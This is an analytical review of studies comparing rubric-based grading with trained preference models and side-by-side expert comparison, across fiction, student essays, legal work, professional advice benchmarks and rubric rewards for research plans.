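In one example from the study, the two predictors ranked 22 stories that answer a prompt about a necromancer. The criteria predictor's top choice was a scene between a master and an apprentice, about half of it dialogue. It had full marks on every criterion for rising tension and payoff, and zero on both criteria for voice. The trained model's top choice was a first-person account with no dialogue, whose narrator begins "I was never one for grand gestures" and goes on to describe a murdered child. It had zero on every criterion for rising tension and payoff, and full marks on both criteria for voice. Each predictor ranked the other's top choice about tenth.

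The same difference appeared across 7,236 stories that language models wrote for the study. The criteria predictor favored escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the trained model favored rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice.

The list included voice, and the grader gave the quiet story credit for it, but the criteria predictor gave voice less weight than tension and payoff. So the disagreement is partly about weights, and a developer could see this in the marks and adjust the weights. The trained model also favored subtext and ambiguity, which may be harder to recover this way.

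No reader said which necromancer story was better either, so the researchers could only compare the two predictors with each other. On average, the trained model's favorite was at about the 70th percentile of the criteria predictor's ranking, while the criteria predictor's favorite was at about the 60th percentile of the trained model's. This is consistent with the trained model taking the listed qualities into account along with others, but both rankings could be wrong.

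Better evidence comes from forum prompts that several writers had answered and readers had already voted on. When the two predictors picked different stories for the same prompt, readers had favored the trained model's pick about 1.5 times as often as the criteria predictor's. The trained model therefore captures something about these readers' preferences that the criteria do not express.

### Popularity or excellence

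Predicting which stories readers favored may require little knowledge of what makes a story excellent. On r/WritingPrompts, a story counted as favored if its score reached 10, so the task separates stories that some readers noticed and liked from stories that few did. It does not test what distinguishes a superb story from a competent one with the same number of votes. Scores also depend on when a story was posted and where it appeared in the thread. The researchers could not check whether well-known authors attracted votes, because the data do not record who wrote each story.

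The expert choices seem to fit the same pattern. Wigleaf, a magazine of very short fiction, publishes an annual Top 50 that a guest editor chooses from a longlist. On that task the trained model did no better than the criteria, while 43% of the shared preference in the crowd's votes remained unexplained. Across 28 tasks in all seven fields, gaps were smallest for expert selections and largest for crowd votes, and they tended to grow with the number of people in each decision.

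Spangher and colleagues connect this pattern to what the sociologist Harry Collins calls collective tacit knowledge, the norms that a group shares and keeps changing without writing them down. Popularity is another possible explanation. A large crowd rewards whatever is familiar, timely or easy to like, and a model trained on its votes learns to do the same. In *Calibrated Surprise*, Zou and Xu (2026) argue that lists of criteria lose the overall judgment of a work and that votes pull the standard toward average taste, even though the best work tends to be unusual.

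But the Wigleaf result does not show that a list of criteria can capture expert taste. Its two AUCs, 0.605 and 0.593, are both close to chance (0.5), so neither predictor found much of a preference that the criteria could have missed. The task was hard because the rejected stories had also made the longlist, and a dataset of only 1,568 stories gave the trained model little to learn from. The editors' preferences may be easy to state, or they may depend on something neither predictor captured.

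Peer review gives some reason to doubt that the gap is only about crowds. Criteria captured 58% of the shared preference in citations, 61% in conference acceptance, and 64% in prizes or selection as a highlight. These shares differ much less than those for fiction, though Spangher and colleagues say more searching might still close the gap for highlighted papers.

The peer review data also show that a trained model can miss much of human judgment. The average recommendation of a random half of a paper's reviewers predicted the conference's decision with an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.777 for the trained model. People who had read the paper evidently shared views that the model did not capture. Fiction editors may also share such views, in which case the gap between the trained model and the criteria on fiction understates what the criteria lose. Most of the fiction tasks have only one outcome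 per story, so the same check can't be made for them.

Spangher and colleagues did not train a model on either score. They expect that rewarding writing for meeting a list of criteria will move it away from preferences the list leaves out. The necromancer comparison makes that plausible, but they leave the test to future work. They have shown only that, on one large forum, criteria miss part of what readers vote for, and that changes to the wording, the graders and the search have so far reduced that part without eliminating it.

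### Whether qualities can be added up

Sadler's objection that criteria interact applies even when no criterion is missing. Zou and Xu (2026), in *Creative Quality Alignment*, make a similar case about fiction, where a character's psychology shapes the logic of the plot, the plot limits the tone, and the tone affects the theme. A weighted sum of criterion scores has no term for these connections.

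They compare this to a basic fact of statistics. If half the stories in a collection are funny and half are sad, the share that are both could be anywhere from zero to half. In the same way, they argue, separate marks for plot and tone cannot show how well the two work together.

The argument is right about what a weighted sum leaves out, as in the earlier example of the detective story. But Zou and Xu also say that a weighted sum assumes the qualities are statistically independent, which it does not. Good plots and good characters can occur together in most stories without making the sum inaccurate. The sum is wrong only if a good plot is worth more, or less, when the characters are good. Experiments are needed to find out whether that happens often enough to affect rankings.

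Spangher and colleagues replaced their method of combining the marks with several others that can represent connections between criteria, including one with a term for every pair. None predicted choices on new texts any better. They also found that the part of the trained model's score that the criteria could not reproduce accounted for 85% of the gap on r/WritingPrompts. So the problem in predicting votes was mostly information missing from the marks, rather than how the predictor combined them. The connections may matter more to an experienced editor than to voters, or a grader's coarse marks may hide them.

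Zou and Xu came to their view after their own grading scheme failed. It had six main qualities, each divided into two or three narrower ones, some of which were divided again. Their annotators could tell when a paragraph did not work as a whole but could not attribute the fault to any one quality, and forcing them to choose distorted their judgment. Zou and Xu believe that a scheme with only three qualities would have the same flaw. Their account of grading with such a scheme is believable, but they give no figures to support it.

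Next they recorded experts explaining their judgments in conversation and trained a small language model (7 billion parameters) on about 100 of these explanations. They tested the model on 20 pairs of options for the same point in a story, with one option in each pair better than the other, and used the model's probabilities to measure how strongly the context supported each option. After training, the better option's average advantage over the worse one rose from 14.37 to 23.94, while 20 pairs about factual matters showed no clear change.

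The result is fragile. Zou and Xu tested the model at seven stages of training and reported the stage with the strongest result, where p was 0.041. Only one other stage had a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, at 0.049. After training, the model also gave lower probabilities to passages written by published authors. Above all, the experiment never compared a list of criteria with an overall judgment, so it provides no evidence about how much a weighted sum loses. It does offer slight evidence that expert explanations can teach a small model something about fiction.

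### What a high total can hide

Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, analyzed the scores of 30 Korean essays to see where the points came from. Students from elementary school to high school wrote six of the essays, and four language models wrote the other 24. Three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature marked every essay against 16 criteria worth a total of 100 points. The essays are argumentative, not fiction, but 20 of the points were for creativity.

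| Criterion | Maximum | Pupils | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and standard usage | 10 | 5.28 | 10.00 |
| Suitably formal style | 5 | 1.39 | 4.86 |
| Creative content | 10 | 4.44 | 1.39 |
| Creative expression | 10 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | 5 | 3.89 | 2.71 |
| Total for all 16 criteria | 100 | 53.44 | 71.79 |

The models led by 18.35 points, of which 8.19, or 44.7%, came from spelling and formal style. Their essays received the maximum for spelling in all 72 marks. The pupils were ahead on creative content and natural phrasing, and tied with the best of the four models on creative expression. When scores are summed, points for easy criteria can make up for missing the one that matters, which is called compensation. The models' perfect spelling alone was worth more than the pupils' combined lead on the two creativity criteria.

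It is unclear whether compensation produced the wrong winner. The models also led on evidence, organization and every other part of the argument, so a good judge might have preferred their essays anyway. The three readers gave no separate overall verdict that could settle the question. They had also helped write the list after learning which earlier essays came from models, and they guessed the source of each essay as they marked it. They may have found some essays more creative because they thought a child wrote them.

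The readers also disagreed about the qualities on which the pupils did well. The reliability of their averaged marks, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.82 for the total but 0.41 for creative content, 0.36 for creative expression and 0.23 for natural phrasing. One reader found every model's phrasing more natural than the pupils', and another found the opposite. A developer who looked only at the 0.82 would think the list reliable and miss that much of the agreement might come from criteria such as spelling. The scoring format probably increased the disagreement, since creative content earned either 10 points or none.

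### Agreement without a list

Judgments of creativity can be consistent, even though the three undergraduates disagreed. Psychologists have studied creativity since the early 1980s with the consensual assessment technique, which Teresa Amabile developed. People who know a field well rate a set of poems, stories or other works for creativity. They work separately, without a definition or a list of criteria, and judge the works against one another instead of against an ideal. The researchers then check whether the ratings agree. Suitable experts usually agree well enough for psychologists to use their average rating as a measure of creativity.

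This agreement is the strongest reason to think that graders can do without a list, because it is evidence that an overall judgment is more than a private reaction. But experts with the same training may share the same prejudices, and a panel that agrees about poems of widely different quality may still be unable to rank the best three. The technique also doesn't show that criteria would fail, because the judges were never asked for their reasons and might have been able to state them.

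Spangher and colleagues cite similar findings from other fields. Mathematicians agreed on which proofs are beautiful but disagreed when they had to rate each proof on an absolute scale. Food inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time. Having the inspectors review one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not. Written criteria are evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for agreement.

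### Criteria for each prompt

Defenders of lists can reply that most of this evidence concerns lists that are too general. A criterion such as "micro-tension keeps pages turning" suits a thriller better than an elegy. Writer-R1, a system for creative writing with language models, derives criteria for each prompt. With a list made for the necromancer prompt, a grader could check what must be given up for the magic and who has to give it up, which is far more useful for that story than checking whether the plot has a payoff.

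The results on moderators support fitting criteria to their setting. When Spangher and colleagues pooled the four forums in the table, the criteria predicted removals with an AUC of only 0.606. Within the forum about books, the AUC was 0.837. The criteria could express the standards of that forum's moderators, but those standards differed from the ones used elsewhere, and a predictor that averaged over all four forums obscured the difference.

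Tailoring helped less with predicting votes on stories. Fitting separate criteria predictors to different groups of r/WritingPrompts stories and pooling the results left a gap of 0.126, compared with 0.124 for a single predictor. This suggests that a list of criteria for each genre would not be enough. But the study did not test new criteria for each prompt, and a genre is much broader than a prompt, so Writer-R1's approach could do better.

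Whoever writes criteria for a single prompt still has to anticipate how a good answer will work. They might expect the story to show that the necromancer loses something by using magic, and give that criterion a high weight. A writer might then leave the loss unstated and imply it through the narrator's calm. A perceptive grader could decide that the story meets the criterion, but a literal one would mark it as unmet.

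## Strategy and professional advice: lists against side-by-side comparison

People who ask for advice have often misjudged their own problem. The best answer may then set aside their request, as in the bakery example, and leave many of the listed criteria unmet.

Advice can also depend on a single fact. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026), a test of whether language models notice what kind of problem they face, gives the example of a takeover offer that expires in 48 hours and bars the company from negotiating with anyone else for 60 days. Models value the company from its projected cash flows and compare the result with the price. Maloo argues that the terms matter more, because a buyer would not rush the seller unless it thought the company was worth more than the offer. A list could award 3 points out of 30 for mentioning the deadline, but if Maloo is right, the deadline also changes how much the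 items behind the other 27 points matter.

Grading against a list of criteria can also miss whether an answer takes a suitably firm position. A lawyer's memo can set out every argument for and against signing a contract and still not help the client decide. A grader gives points for each argument and may accept a hedged last sentence as meeting a criterion such as "reaches a conclusion". Whether the conclusion is firm enough, or too firm for the evidence, depends on the rest of the memo.

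Comparative judgment avoids these difficulties, at least in principle, because nobody has to know beforehand what good advice would contain.

### Thirty legal tasks judged both ways

In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practicing lawyers try both methods on the same 30 tasks. The tasks came from a private collection owned by Harvey, a legal AI company. They included rewriting an indemnification clause in a client's favor, answering the arguments in an opponent's brief, and telling a client what it may do between signing and closing a merger. Legal experts had written a list of 2 to 26 criteria for each task. The lists added points for structure, style and substance, and subtracted points for faults such as invented facts.

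To compare the two methods, the researchers needed a standard independent of both, so they built differences in quality into the answers. They did not use court results because a strong brief can lose on bad facts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" answers to each task, following a prompt that set six qualities to the same level: depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, nuance and judgment. The prompt defined judgment as how decisively the answer takes positions that the material supports. The differences were deliberately modest. When GPT-5.4 compared neighboring levels, it preferred the better answer 69% of the time in one test and 67% in the other.

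Each lawyer alternated between scoring three answers, one from each level, against the list on one task and choosing the better answer in each of the three pairs on the next, with no ties allowed. This produced 1,539 list scores and 1,530 choices.

| Result | List | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Single judgments that favored the better answer | 54.2% | 66.9% |
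| Tasks on which "excellent" ranked above "intermediate" overall | 57% | 97% |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The criteria usually did not distinguish excellent answers from intermediate ones. When Yang and colleagues compared the two on one criterion at a time, both earned the same points in 75.4% of cases. The excellent answer earned more in 14.1% and fewer in 10.5%. Harvey's explanations of 84 criteria from five of the lists suggest a possible reason. Most of the criteria related to the six qualities, but mainly to completeness, and two memos can cover the same points with very different skill.

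Eight language models that graded the same work also did better with comparisons than with lists. GPT-5.4's list scores put the best answers slightly behind the weakest. From intermediate to excellent answers, the average points it awarded rose from 9.4 to 10.3, but the points it deducted rose from 1.9 to 3.0. An answer that attempts more gives a grader more to penalize. Among the lawyers, removing the deductions made little difference.

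### Why one gap is six times the other

The advantage of comparison is 0.758 by rank correlation but only 0.127 by win rate, the share of single judgments that favored the better answer. Both measures use the same judgments, but the win rate scores each lawyer's choice separately, while the rank correlation combines everyone's judgments on a task before checking the order of the answers. By win rate, the lawyers were right about two times in three.

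Combining the judgments makes a large difference. Each pair of levels within a task received about 17 choices. If 17 people choose independently, the majority is right about 93% of the time when each person is right 66.9% of the time, but only about 64% of the time when each is right 54.2% of the time. The actual results were close to this. The lawyers' combined choices put 91% of pairs in the intended order, while their average list scores put 57% in order.

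The correlation also moves in large steps, because there are only three levels to rank. Without ties it is

ρ = 1 − Σd² / 4

where d is the difference between a level's intended rank and the rank it received. A perfect order gives 1. Swapping two neighbors gives 0.5, and a complete reversal gives −1.

Averaging across graders can also make overall marks more reliable. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability was 0.58 for a single professor's grades and 0.96 for the average of all 17.

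The rank correlation is the better guide for a developer who can pay for many judgments of each kind of answer, while a client who asks one lawyer to choose between two memos should expect something closer to 66.9%. Adding more graders cannot make up for a merit missing from the list they all use.

### How much of the preference is length

The better answers were nearly always longer. The typical excellent answer had about twice as many words as the intermediate one, and always picking the longer answer would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of pairs. The lawyers matched it in 66.9%, so they were clearly not judging by length alone.

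To find out how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 pairs again. The excellent answer stayed the same, but Claude rewrote the weaker one to be longer than the excellent answer by about as many words as it had been shorter. The lawyers chose the excellent answer 70.3% of the time before the change and 43.7% afterward.

A simple model splits the original preference into a part that goes with length (L) and a part that does not (Q), both in percentage points:

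before = 50 + Q + L
after = 50 + Q − L

Solving these gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the 20.3-point advantage above chance. The estimate is rough, and other qualities could plausibly account for anywhere from 6% to 57% of the advantage.

With length balanced, the model implies that lawyers would choose the excellent answer 57.0% of the time, only 2.8 points above the lists' 54.2% in the main experiment. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 300 pairs came from a few lawyers and left out the contrast between good and intermediate answers. Length may also have raised the list scores. Still, the experiment doesn't show that comparison would keep much of its lead if all the answers were equally long.

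A preference for longer answers is not always a bias. In legal work, extra words often cover an exception or a second reading of a clause, and a client may need both. Lengthening the weaker answers may also have improved them. In the original pairs, the preference did not grow steadily with the difference in length. Lawyers chose the better answer 64.0% of the time when the difference was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest. They may have noticed which answer was longer without caring how much longer it was.

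The same doubt applies to the time saved. Two minutes is not long for reading two legal documents, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that shortcuts such as favoring the longer document may explain part of the speed.

### An easier task or an unlisted merit

Yang and colleagues suggest two reasons, apart from length, why comparison might do better. People may find it easier to say which of two things is better than to score one alone, or lawyers may recognize merits that the lists leave out, such as persuasive force and strategic judgment. Only the second reason supports the idea that grading against lists loses judgment, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

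The results by seniority may help explain why side-by-side comparison works. If it works by letting experts use knowledge that nobody wrote down, the most experienced lawyers should benefit most.

| Years in practice | Tasks judged | Right with a list | Right by comparison | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 33 | 64.9% | 74.6% | 10 |
| 4–7 | 212 | 55.5% | 74.3% | 19 |
| 8–11 | 361 | 55.5% | 67.5% | 12 |
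| 12–15 | 153 | 51.4% | 68.6% | 17 |
| 16–19 | 89 | 55.0% | 63.7% | 9 |
| 20 or more | 162 | 50.6% | 55.7% | 5 |

The gain was smallest among the most senior lawyers, which fits the easier-task explanation better. But they scored close to chance with either method, so they may not have shared the idea of excellence in the prompt. They may also have been less swayed by length, which would have lowered their scores in this experiment. Measured by rank correlation, however, the least experienced lawyers gained the least, though they judged only 33 tasks.

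The model graders' results are another reason to be careful about the standard itself. Claude Opus 4.8 matched the intended order 89.0% of the time, far more often than the lawyers did. It may judge legal work more consistently, but it may also be good at recognizing what another Claude model writes when a prompt asks for excellence.

These answers also improved in every respect at once, which real answers usually don't. A brief can be thorough but unclear, for example. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge 1,500 further pairs in which the six qualities varied separately. Side-by-side comparison kept a similar lead over lists, at 58% to 45%, though no lawyer judged those pairs.

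The lists may also have been poor. One had only two criteria, and when several lawyers scored the same answer against the same list, their agreement was moderate, at 0.442 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Better lists might narrow the gap considerably. Other researchers can test this by writing new lists, because the answers and judgments are public.

### The case for lists in legal grading

Nagl accepts that comparison is the strongest challenge to lists when the only aim is to rank answers, but objects to how the experiment tested it. Nobody had checked the lists against graded answers beforehand. The test answers also covered the same issues at three levels of polish, a difference that lists are weak at detecting. Real answers also differ in which issues they discuss, which lists detect well.

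The review's larger objection is that choosing between two answers doesn't give either one a grade that is independent of the other. A memo can win every comparison simply because the others are worse. German law entitles exam candidates to the essential reasons for their grade, and a preference alone doesn't provide them. A client deciding whether to act on a memo has much the same problem, since a memo can be better than another and still be unsafe to follow. Nagl concludes that comparison, as people now use it, is better suited to ranking models than to grading exams.

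Evidence also suggests that lists help model graders. In one study in the review, GPT-5 graded the final exams of four American law courses. Its marks correlated with the professor's at 0.66 to 0.80 with only a bare prompt, and at 0.78 to 0.93 with the professor's list. Letting it compare answers with one another while using the list brought no further improvement. One might expect some gain if comparing were easier in itself, although what is easier for a busy lawyer may not be easier for GPT-5. The professors' grades presumably reflected their own lists too, which would favor any grader that used those lists.

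A Polish study in the same review shows that a list can fail badly even when people who know the law write it. A model grader given the exam committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis awarded 85 to 90 points out of 100 to three judgments written by language models. The committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. In the model's grading, points for everything else probably made up for a fatal mistake. Nagl recommends that examiners define such mistakes in advance and set a penalty for them, but nobody has tested whether this would have caught the three judgments.

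Nagl develops list-based graders and says that this may bias the review. Nagl still counts the weighing of arguments, judgment and persuasiveness among the qualities that may be hard to grade using criteria fixed in advance.

### Requiring the key insight

Maloo goes further than a penalty. Each of the 223 tasks in *KWBench* has a list that normally contains fifteen criteria. Five are mandatory, five reward depth, and five reward the touches expected of an experienced professional. Missing any mandatory criterion reduces the whole score to zero. Otherwise

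score = 0.40 + 0.35g + 0.25i

where g is the share of the depth criteria that the answer meets and i is the share of the last five.

Suppose one answer misses a single mandatory criterion, the one about the key insight, but meets three of the five depth criteria and two of the last five. With the same weights and no zero rule, it would score 0.32 + 0.21 + 0.10, or 0.63. An answer that meets only the mandatory criteria would score 0.40, so it would rank below the first answer without the zero rule and above it with the rule.

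One task asks for a performance improvement plan for a gifted senior engineer whose behavior has driven three colleagues to quit. The file mentions in passing that the engineer once sued a former employer for wrongful termination and is the only person who looks after three critical systems. The plan may therefore end up as evidence in court. It should set goals that the engineer can meet alone, because someone who fails a goal such as "take part in code reviews" can blame uncooperative colleagues. It should also require the engineer to document the three systems. Every leading model that Maloo tested wrote a conventional plan with collaborative goals and scored zero.

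The best of the 16 models, Claude Opus 4.6, met all the mandatory criteria on 27.9% of tasks. On the tasks where it scored zero, it still met about 60% of the depth criteria, so simply adding up the criteria it met would have given it substantial credit for work on the wrong problem. Maloo describes models writing 3,000 words of the wrong analysis, which a hurried reader comparing two answers might well prefer.

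This is good evidence that a list can reward insight, provided that someone has had the insight first. Maloo drew 185 of the tasks from real incidents and recorded an expert's reading of each situation, including the one realization that separates a sound analysis from a plausible wrong one. Language models then drafted criteria from those notes, and Maloo chose among them. There are no such notes for a question that no expert has worked through, so criteria can't be drafted this way.

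The zero rule also makes an omission more damaging to the score. An adviser might recommend negotiating a paid departure once the systems are documented, instead of giving the engineer a plan. That might be the best advice available, but a literal grader would give it zero because it contains no goals for the engineer to meet alone. Under an ordinary sum, it would still have earned some points.

It is hard to say how often this happens, because Maloo did not give the tasks to human professionals. On 107 of the 223 tasks, no model passed. Many of these tasks may expose a real weakness in the models, but some may have lists that accept only one of several good readings. Practitioners checked the scenarios and the expert reasoning, but not the models' answers. One model, Gemini 3 Flash, did all the grading, and the zero rule magnifies its mistakes. A grader that is right 97% of the time on each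 criterion would wrongly fail about one in seven answers that deserve to pass all five criteria.

### Expert comparison in 44 occupations

OpenAI chose comparison for *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), its own test of professional work. The test has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and film editing, and the tasks take a professional seven hours on average. For 220 of them, experts in the occupation ranked unlabeled pieces of work, some by models and one by a human professional. The experts also justified their rankings in detail, so a comparison can include reasons as well as a preference.

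Each comparison took over an hour, while the lawyers' took two minutes. Comparison is evidently quick only when the material is short or the grader doesn't read closely. Even with the extra time, two experts agreed only 71% of the time. A model trained to imitate the experts agreed with them 66% of the time.

Appearance affected these choices, much as length did in the legal experiment. Experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons, the best result at the time. Claude did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its work and layouts more carefully, and made some technical improvements, its win rate rose by five points. Clients have good reason to want readable slides, but a comparison does not show how far good slides made up for weaker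 advice.

*GDPval* also leaves out much of what makes advice difficult. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, and each request supplies the full context, so the models seldom have to work out what the real problem is. Comparable list-based tests have a similar limitation. *Xpertbench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed group, grades 1,346 professional tasks, mostly against 15 to 40 weighted criteria. It kept only tasks with clearly definable criteria for success and dropped those that relied on subjective preference, so it is unlikely to include advice that a list would be bad at grading.

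Models have improved quickly on *GDPval*. When the test launched in 2025, GPT-4o scored 12.4% and GPT-5 scored 38.8%, according to TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*. Both figures count ties as well as wins. Arora's *GDPVAL* (2025) notes that GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% by December 2025.

More recent results are harder to compare with these. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page from September 2026, does not include *GDPval* in its tables of professional work. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, uses an adapted version that rates models on the Elo scale used in chess. It put GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which on the usual scale means that Astra would lose about 56% of their direct comparisons. Astra also took fewer steps per task, 24 against 45, and OpenAI had trained it to leave out information that a task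 does not need. The rating alone can't show whether Astra did less thorough work or the graders liked longer documents.

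## Research plans and reports: whether lists penalize unexpected approaches

Carrying out a research plan just to grade it is usually too expensive, so developers use published papers instead. Each paper describes a problem and an approach that worked, and a language model can turn the problem into a question and the approach into a list of criteria. Developers can get thousands of lists this way, but each list is based on a single solution.

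The worry that such lists penalize unexpected approaches is an argument in four steps:

1. A developer draws the criteria from one known solution.
2. A different solution, though equally sound, meets fewer of them.
3. The different solution therefore gets a lower score.
4. A model trained on these scores learns to take the known route.

When criterion scores are summed, the third step follows from the second unless the different solution makes up the lost points elsewhere. The second step depends on what the criteria require, and the fourth depends on what a model carries over from one question to the next.

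Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, give an example of how much the wording of a criterion matters. The task is to design a system that automatically improves the documentation of software tools so that language models can use the tools correctly. One of the ten criteria requires the plan to prevent overfitting (revisions that suit the tasks tried so far but hurt performance on others) by the known method, which is to compare consecutive versions of the documentation to decide when to stop. A plan could reasonably stop when success on a separate set of test tasks levels off instead, but a literal grader would fail it on this criterion.

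Another criterion requires the documentation to stay accurate as the tools change, a result any sound method should achieve. A plan can meet this criterion with an unusual method without losing credit.

A list can also leave novelty unrewarded without penalizing it. None of the ten criteria gives points for an original idea, so an original plan that meets all ten ties with a conventional plan that does the same. The original plan may still be at a disadvantage, because Goel and colleagues limited plans to 750 words, and a writer who uses 200 of them to explain an unfamiliar idea has fewer left for the ten criteria.

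Only criteria that demand the known method give direct support to the second step of the argument. The penalty such lists impose on new approaches therefore depends largely on how many of these criteria they contain.

### How the co-scientist study builds and applies its lists

Goel and colleagues, most of them at Meta, wanted to train a model to propose plans for human researchers' goals. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick read each paper and described up to three insights that were new to it. For each insight, it wrote a research goal, fifteen criteria and a reference solution. Claude Sonnet 4 then cut the criteria to ten and picked the best set for each paper. The machine-learning collection has 6,872 training goals, and similar collections cover medicine and eight other subject areas.

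The instructions for writing these lists required Llama to include features that any solution must have and leave out minor details of the paper's own solution, since several solutions could be valid. But they also required the goal to test whether another researcher could come up with the paper's specific insight. Criteria written for that purpose may reward the insight even when a good plan doesn't need it.

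During training, the grader is a frozen copy of the starting model, Qwen3-30B. It is given the criteria and the reference solution, which the model writing the plan does not have. The grader first lists the plan's weaknesses. For each criterion, it then checks the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, which require, for example, that the plan be specific, well justified and no more expensive than necessary. The plan fails a criterion if that part violates any guideline. The reward is the share of criteria that the plan meets, minus 1 if the plan exceeds the length limit.

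Goel and colleagues anticipated the objection that grading lists penalize unexpected approaches. Their grading prompt describes the reference solution as one possible approach and instructs the grader to accept other design choices that come with a correct rationale. They did not test how well the grader follows this instruction.

One result suggests that a plan can score well without following the paper closely. Claude Sonnet 4 graded answers to a set of machine-learning goals kept out of training. The reference solutions, which summarize the papers' own methods, met only 24.1% of the criteria. A small model, working without the papers, met 12.0% before training and 29.7% afterward. But the summaries were vague and left out important details, which probably explains most of their low score.

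### What the experts tested

For the human evaluation, 25 machine-learning experts compared plans that the model wrote before and after training. Three experts compared the plans for each of 100 goals, with 45 minutes for each comparison.

| What the experts compared | Judgments favoring the trained model |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Meeting the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely research outcome | 73.4% |
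| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clarity about what to do | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | 36.4% |

When all three experts agreed, the trained model won 31 times and lost twice. Its average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. This is good evidence that training on lists from papers can improve plans, though it also makes them more complicated.

The experts did not judge how novel the plans were, so the study can't show whether the trained model became more or less likely to propose an unexpected method. Goel and colleagues leave judgments of novelty and value to the researcher who sets the goal, and they told the experts not to focus on whether the goal itself was novel.

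The experts' ratings of the criteria are more informative. They considered 84% of the criteria at least necessary for a good plan. A 3 on their five-point scale meant a design choice or a useful extra, where a good plan might do something else. At most 16% of the criteria, or about 1.6 on a list of ten, received that rating. A sound plan that missed all of them would lose up to 16 percentage points. That is more than the 6-point gap the experts found between the trained model's plans, which met 79.8% of the criteria, and the untrained model's, which met 73.8%.

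The 16% could be too high because it includes criteria that the experts considered irrelevant or even harmful, which would be a different problem. It could also be too low, since experts may call a criterion necessary because they haven't thought of a way to do without it. They rated the criteria without seeing a plan chosen for its unusual but sound approach.

Model graders were much stricter than the experts. The majority of three leading models agreed with the experts only about a third of the time when most experts thought a plan met a criterion, but about 97% of the time when the experts thought it failed. Goel and colleagues suggest that the models gave less credit for partial success. The models may also be slower to accept an unfamiliar method, but the study did not sort the disagreements by kind of method.

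Dropping the specific criteria would remove this risk but also much of the benefit. Goel and colleagues trained one small model on the full scheme and another on the seven general guidelines alone. Model judges preferred the first model's plans 63.4% of the time.

### Separating the question from the criteria

Some criteria merely restate the question, so a model can earn points by paraphrasing it. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGym*, try to prevent this by writing the question from each paper's goal and background, and the reference answer from its method and experiments. A model proposes some criteria from the question alone and others from the question and answer together. It merges the two sets and keeps the ten criteria that matter most in light of the answer. The collection covers 20,000 papers in computer science, physics and economics.

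To measure the problem, Wang and colleagues used a model to classify whether each criterion could be inferred from the question. The model classified 3.7% of Wang and colleagues' criteria as inferable, compared with 31.3% of the criteria in Goel and colleagues' machine-learning test.

However, criteria that restate the question are the least likely to penalize a new approach, because any plan that does what the question asks will meet them. Suppose three criteria restate the question, four require results and three require the known method. A sound plan that uses a different method scores 0.7. If the developer replaces the three restatements with further details of the known method, the same plan scores 0.4. The replacements could also be neutral, such as a control experiment that every plan needs but few people would think of. The 3.7% doesn't show which kind a list contains.

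The grading instructions in *PaperGym* are also less open to other approaches. A plan passes a criterion only if it does at least as well as the reference answer, and it fails if it lacks specific technical details that the answer contains. An unusual plan will have different details. A careful grader could still accept them as equally good, but the *PaperGym* prompt does not explicitly allow this, unlike the prompt from Goel and colleagues.

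GPT-5.1 met 61.7% of the criteria in the machine-learning test of Goel and colleagues but only 36.6% in the part of *PaperGym* about innovative methods. The criteria in *PaperGym* may be narrower, so that GPT-5.1 lost points for good methods that differed from the published ones, or they may simply be harder to meet. To find out, experts would have to read the plans that failed.

### What happens to novelty after training

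Wang and colleagues found that training on these lists made the plans of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, more novel, whereas the fourth step of the argument implies that they should become less so. The model first learned from a copy of itself that was given the criteria. Three model judges then preferred its plans to the untrained model's for novelty 63.2% of the time. After further training with the list score as the reward, that figure rose to 80.0%, while the win rate for scientific soundness fell from 72.0% to 62.1%.

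In this experiment, the reward increased apparent novelty and reduced soundness. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to the many criteria about methods, which make up 64% of the total, and the fall partly to longer answers that try to meet more criteria.

*Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) uses a more extreme reward. An idea scores 1 if it matches the main contribution of the paper behind the question and 0 otherwise, so even a better idea scores 0 if it differs from the paper's. The researchers chose this design because models are more reliable at detecting similarity than at judging novelty. Two model graders debate whether the ideas match, and a third decides. On 177 expert-labeled examples, the system never rewarded a false match, but it missed 70% of the true ones.

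Even so, the trained model did not seem to become less original. On 30 open questions from doctoral students, experts rated the novelty of its ideas at 3.43 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.83 for the untrained model. They rated the trained model's ideas as slightly less feasible. The trained model had an advantage in the novelty comparison because it wrote ten ideas for each question and submitted the one it considered most novel. Without this selection, a model judge still rated its ideas as more novel on one set of conference papers, by 4.14 to 3.77.

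Rewarding known ideas could increase novelty because those ideas were new when the papers came out, and the model had to find them from the question alone. Over many questions, it may learn to propose a specific mechanism instead of a generic answer. Goel and colleagues also found that a model trained on medical papers improved by 15% on machine-learning goals, so it must have learned something more general than the methods in those papers.

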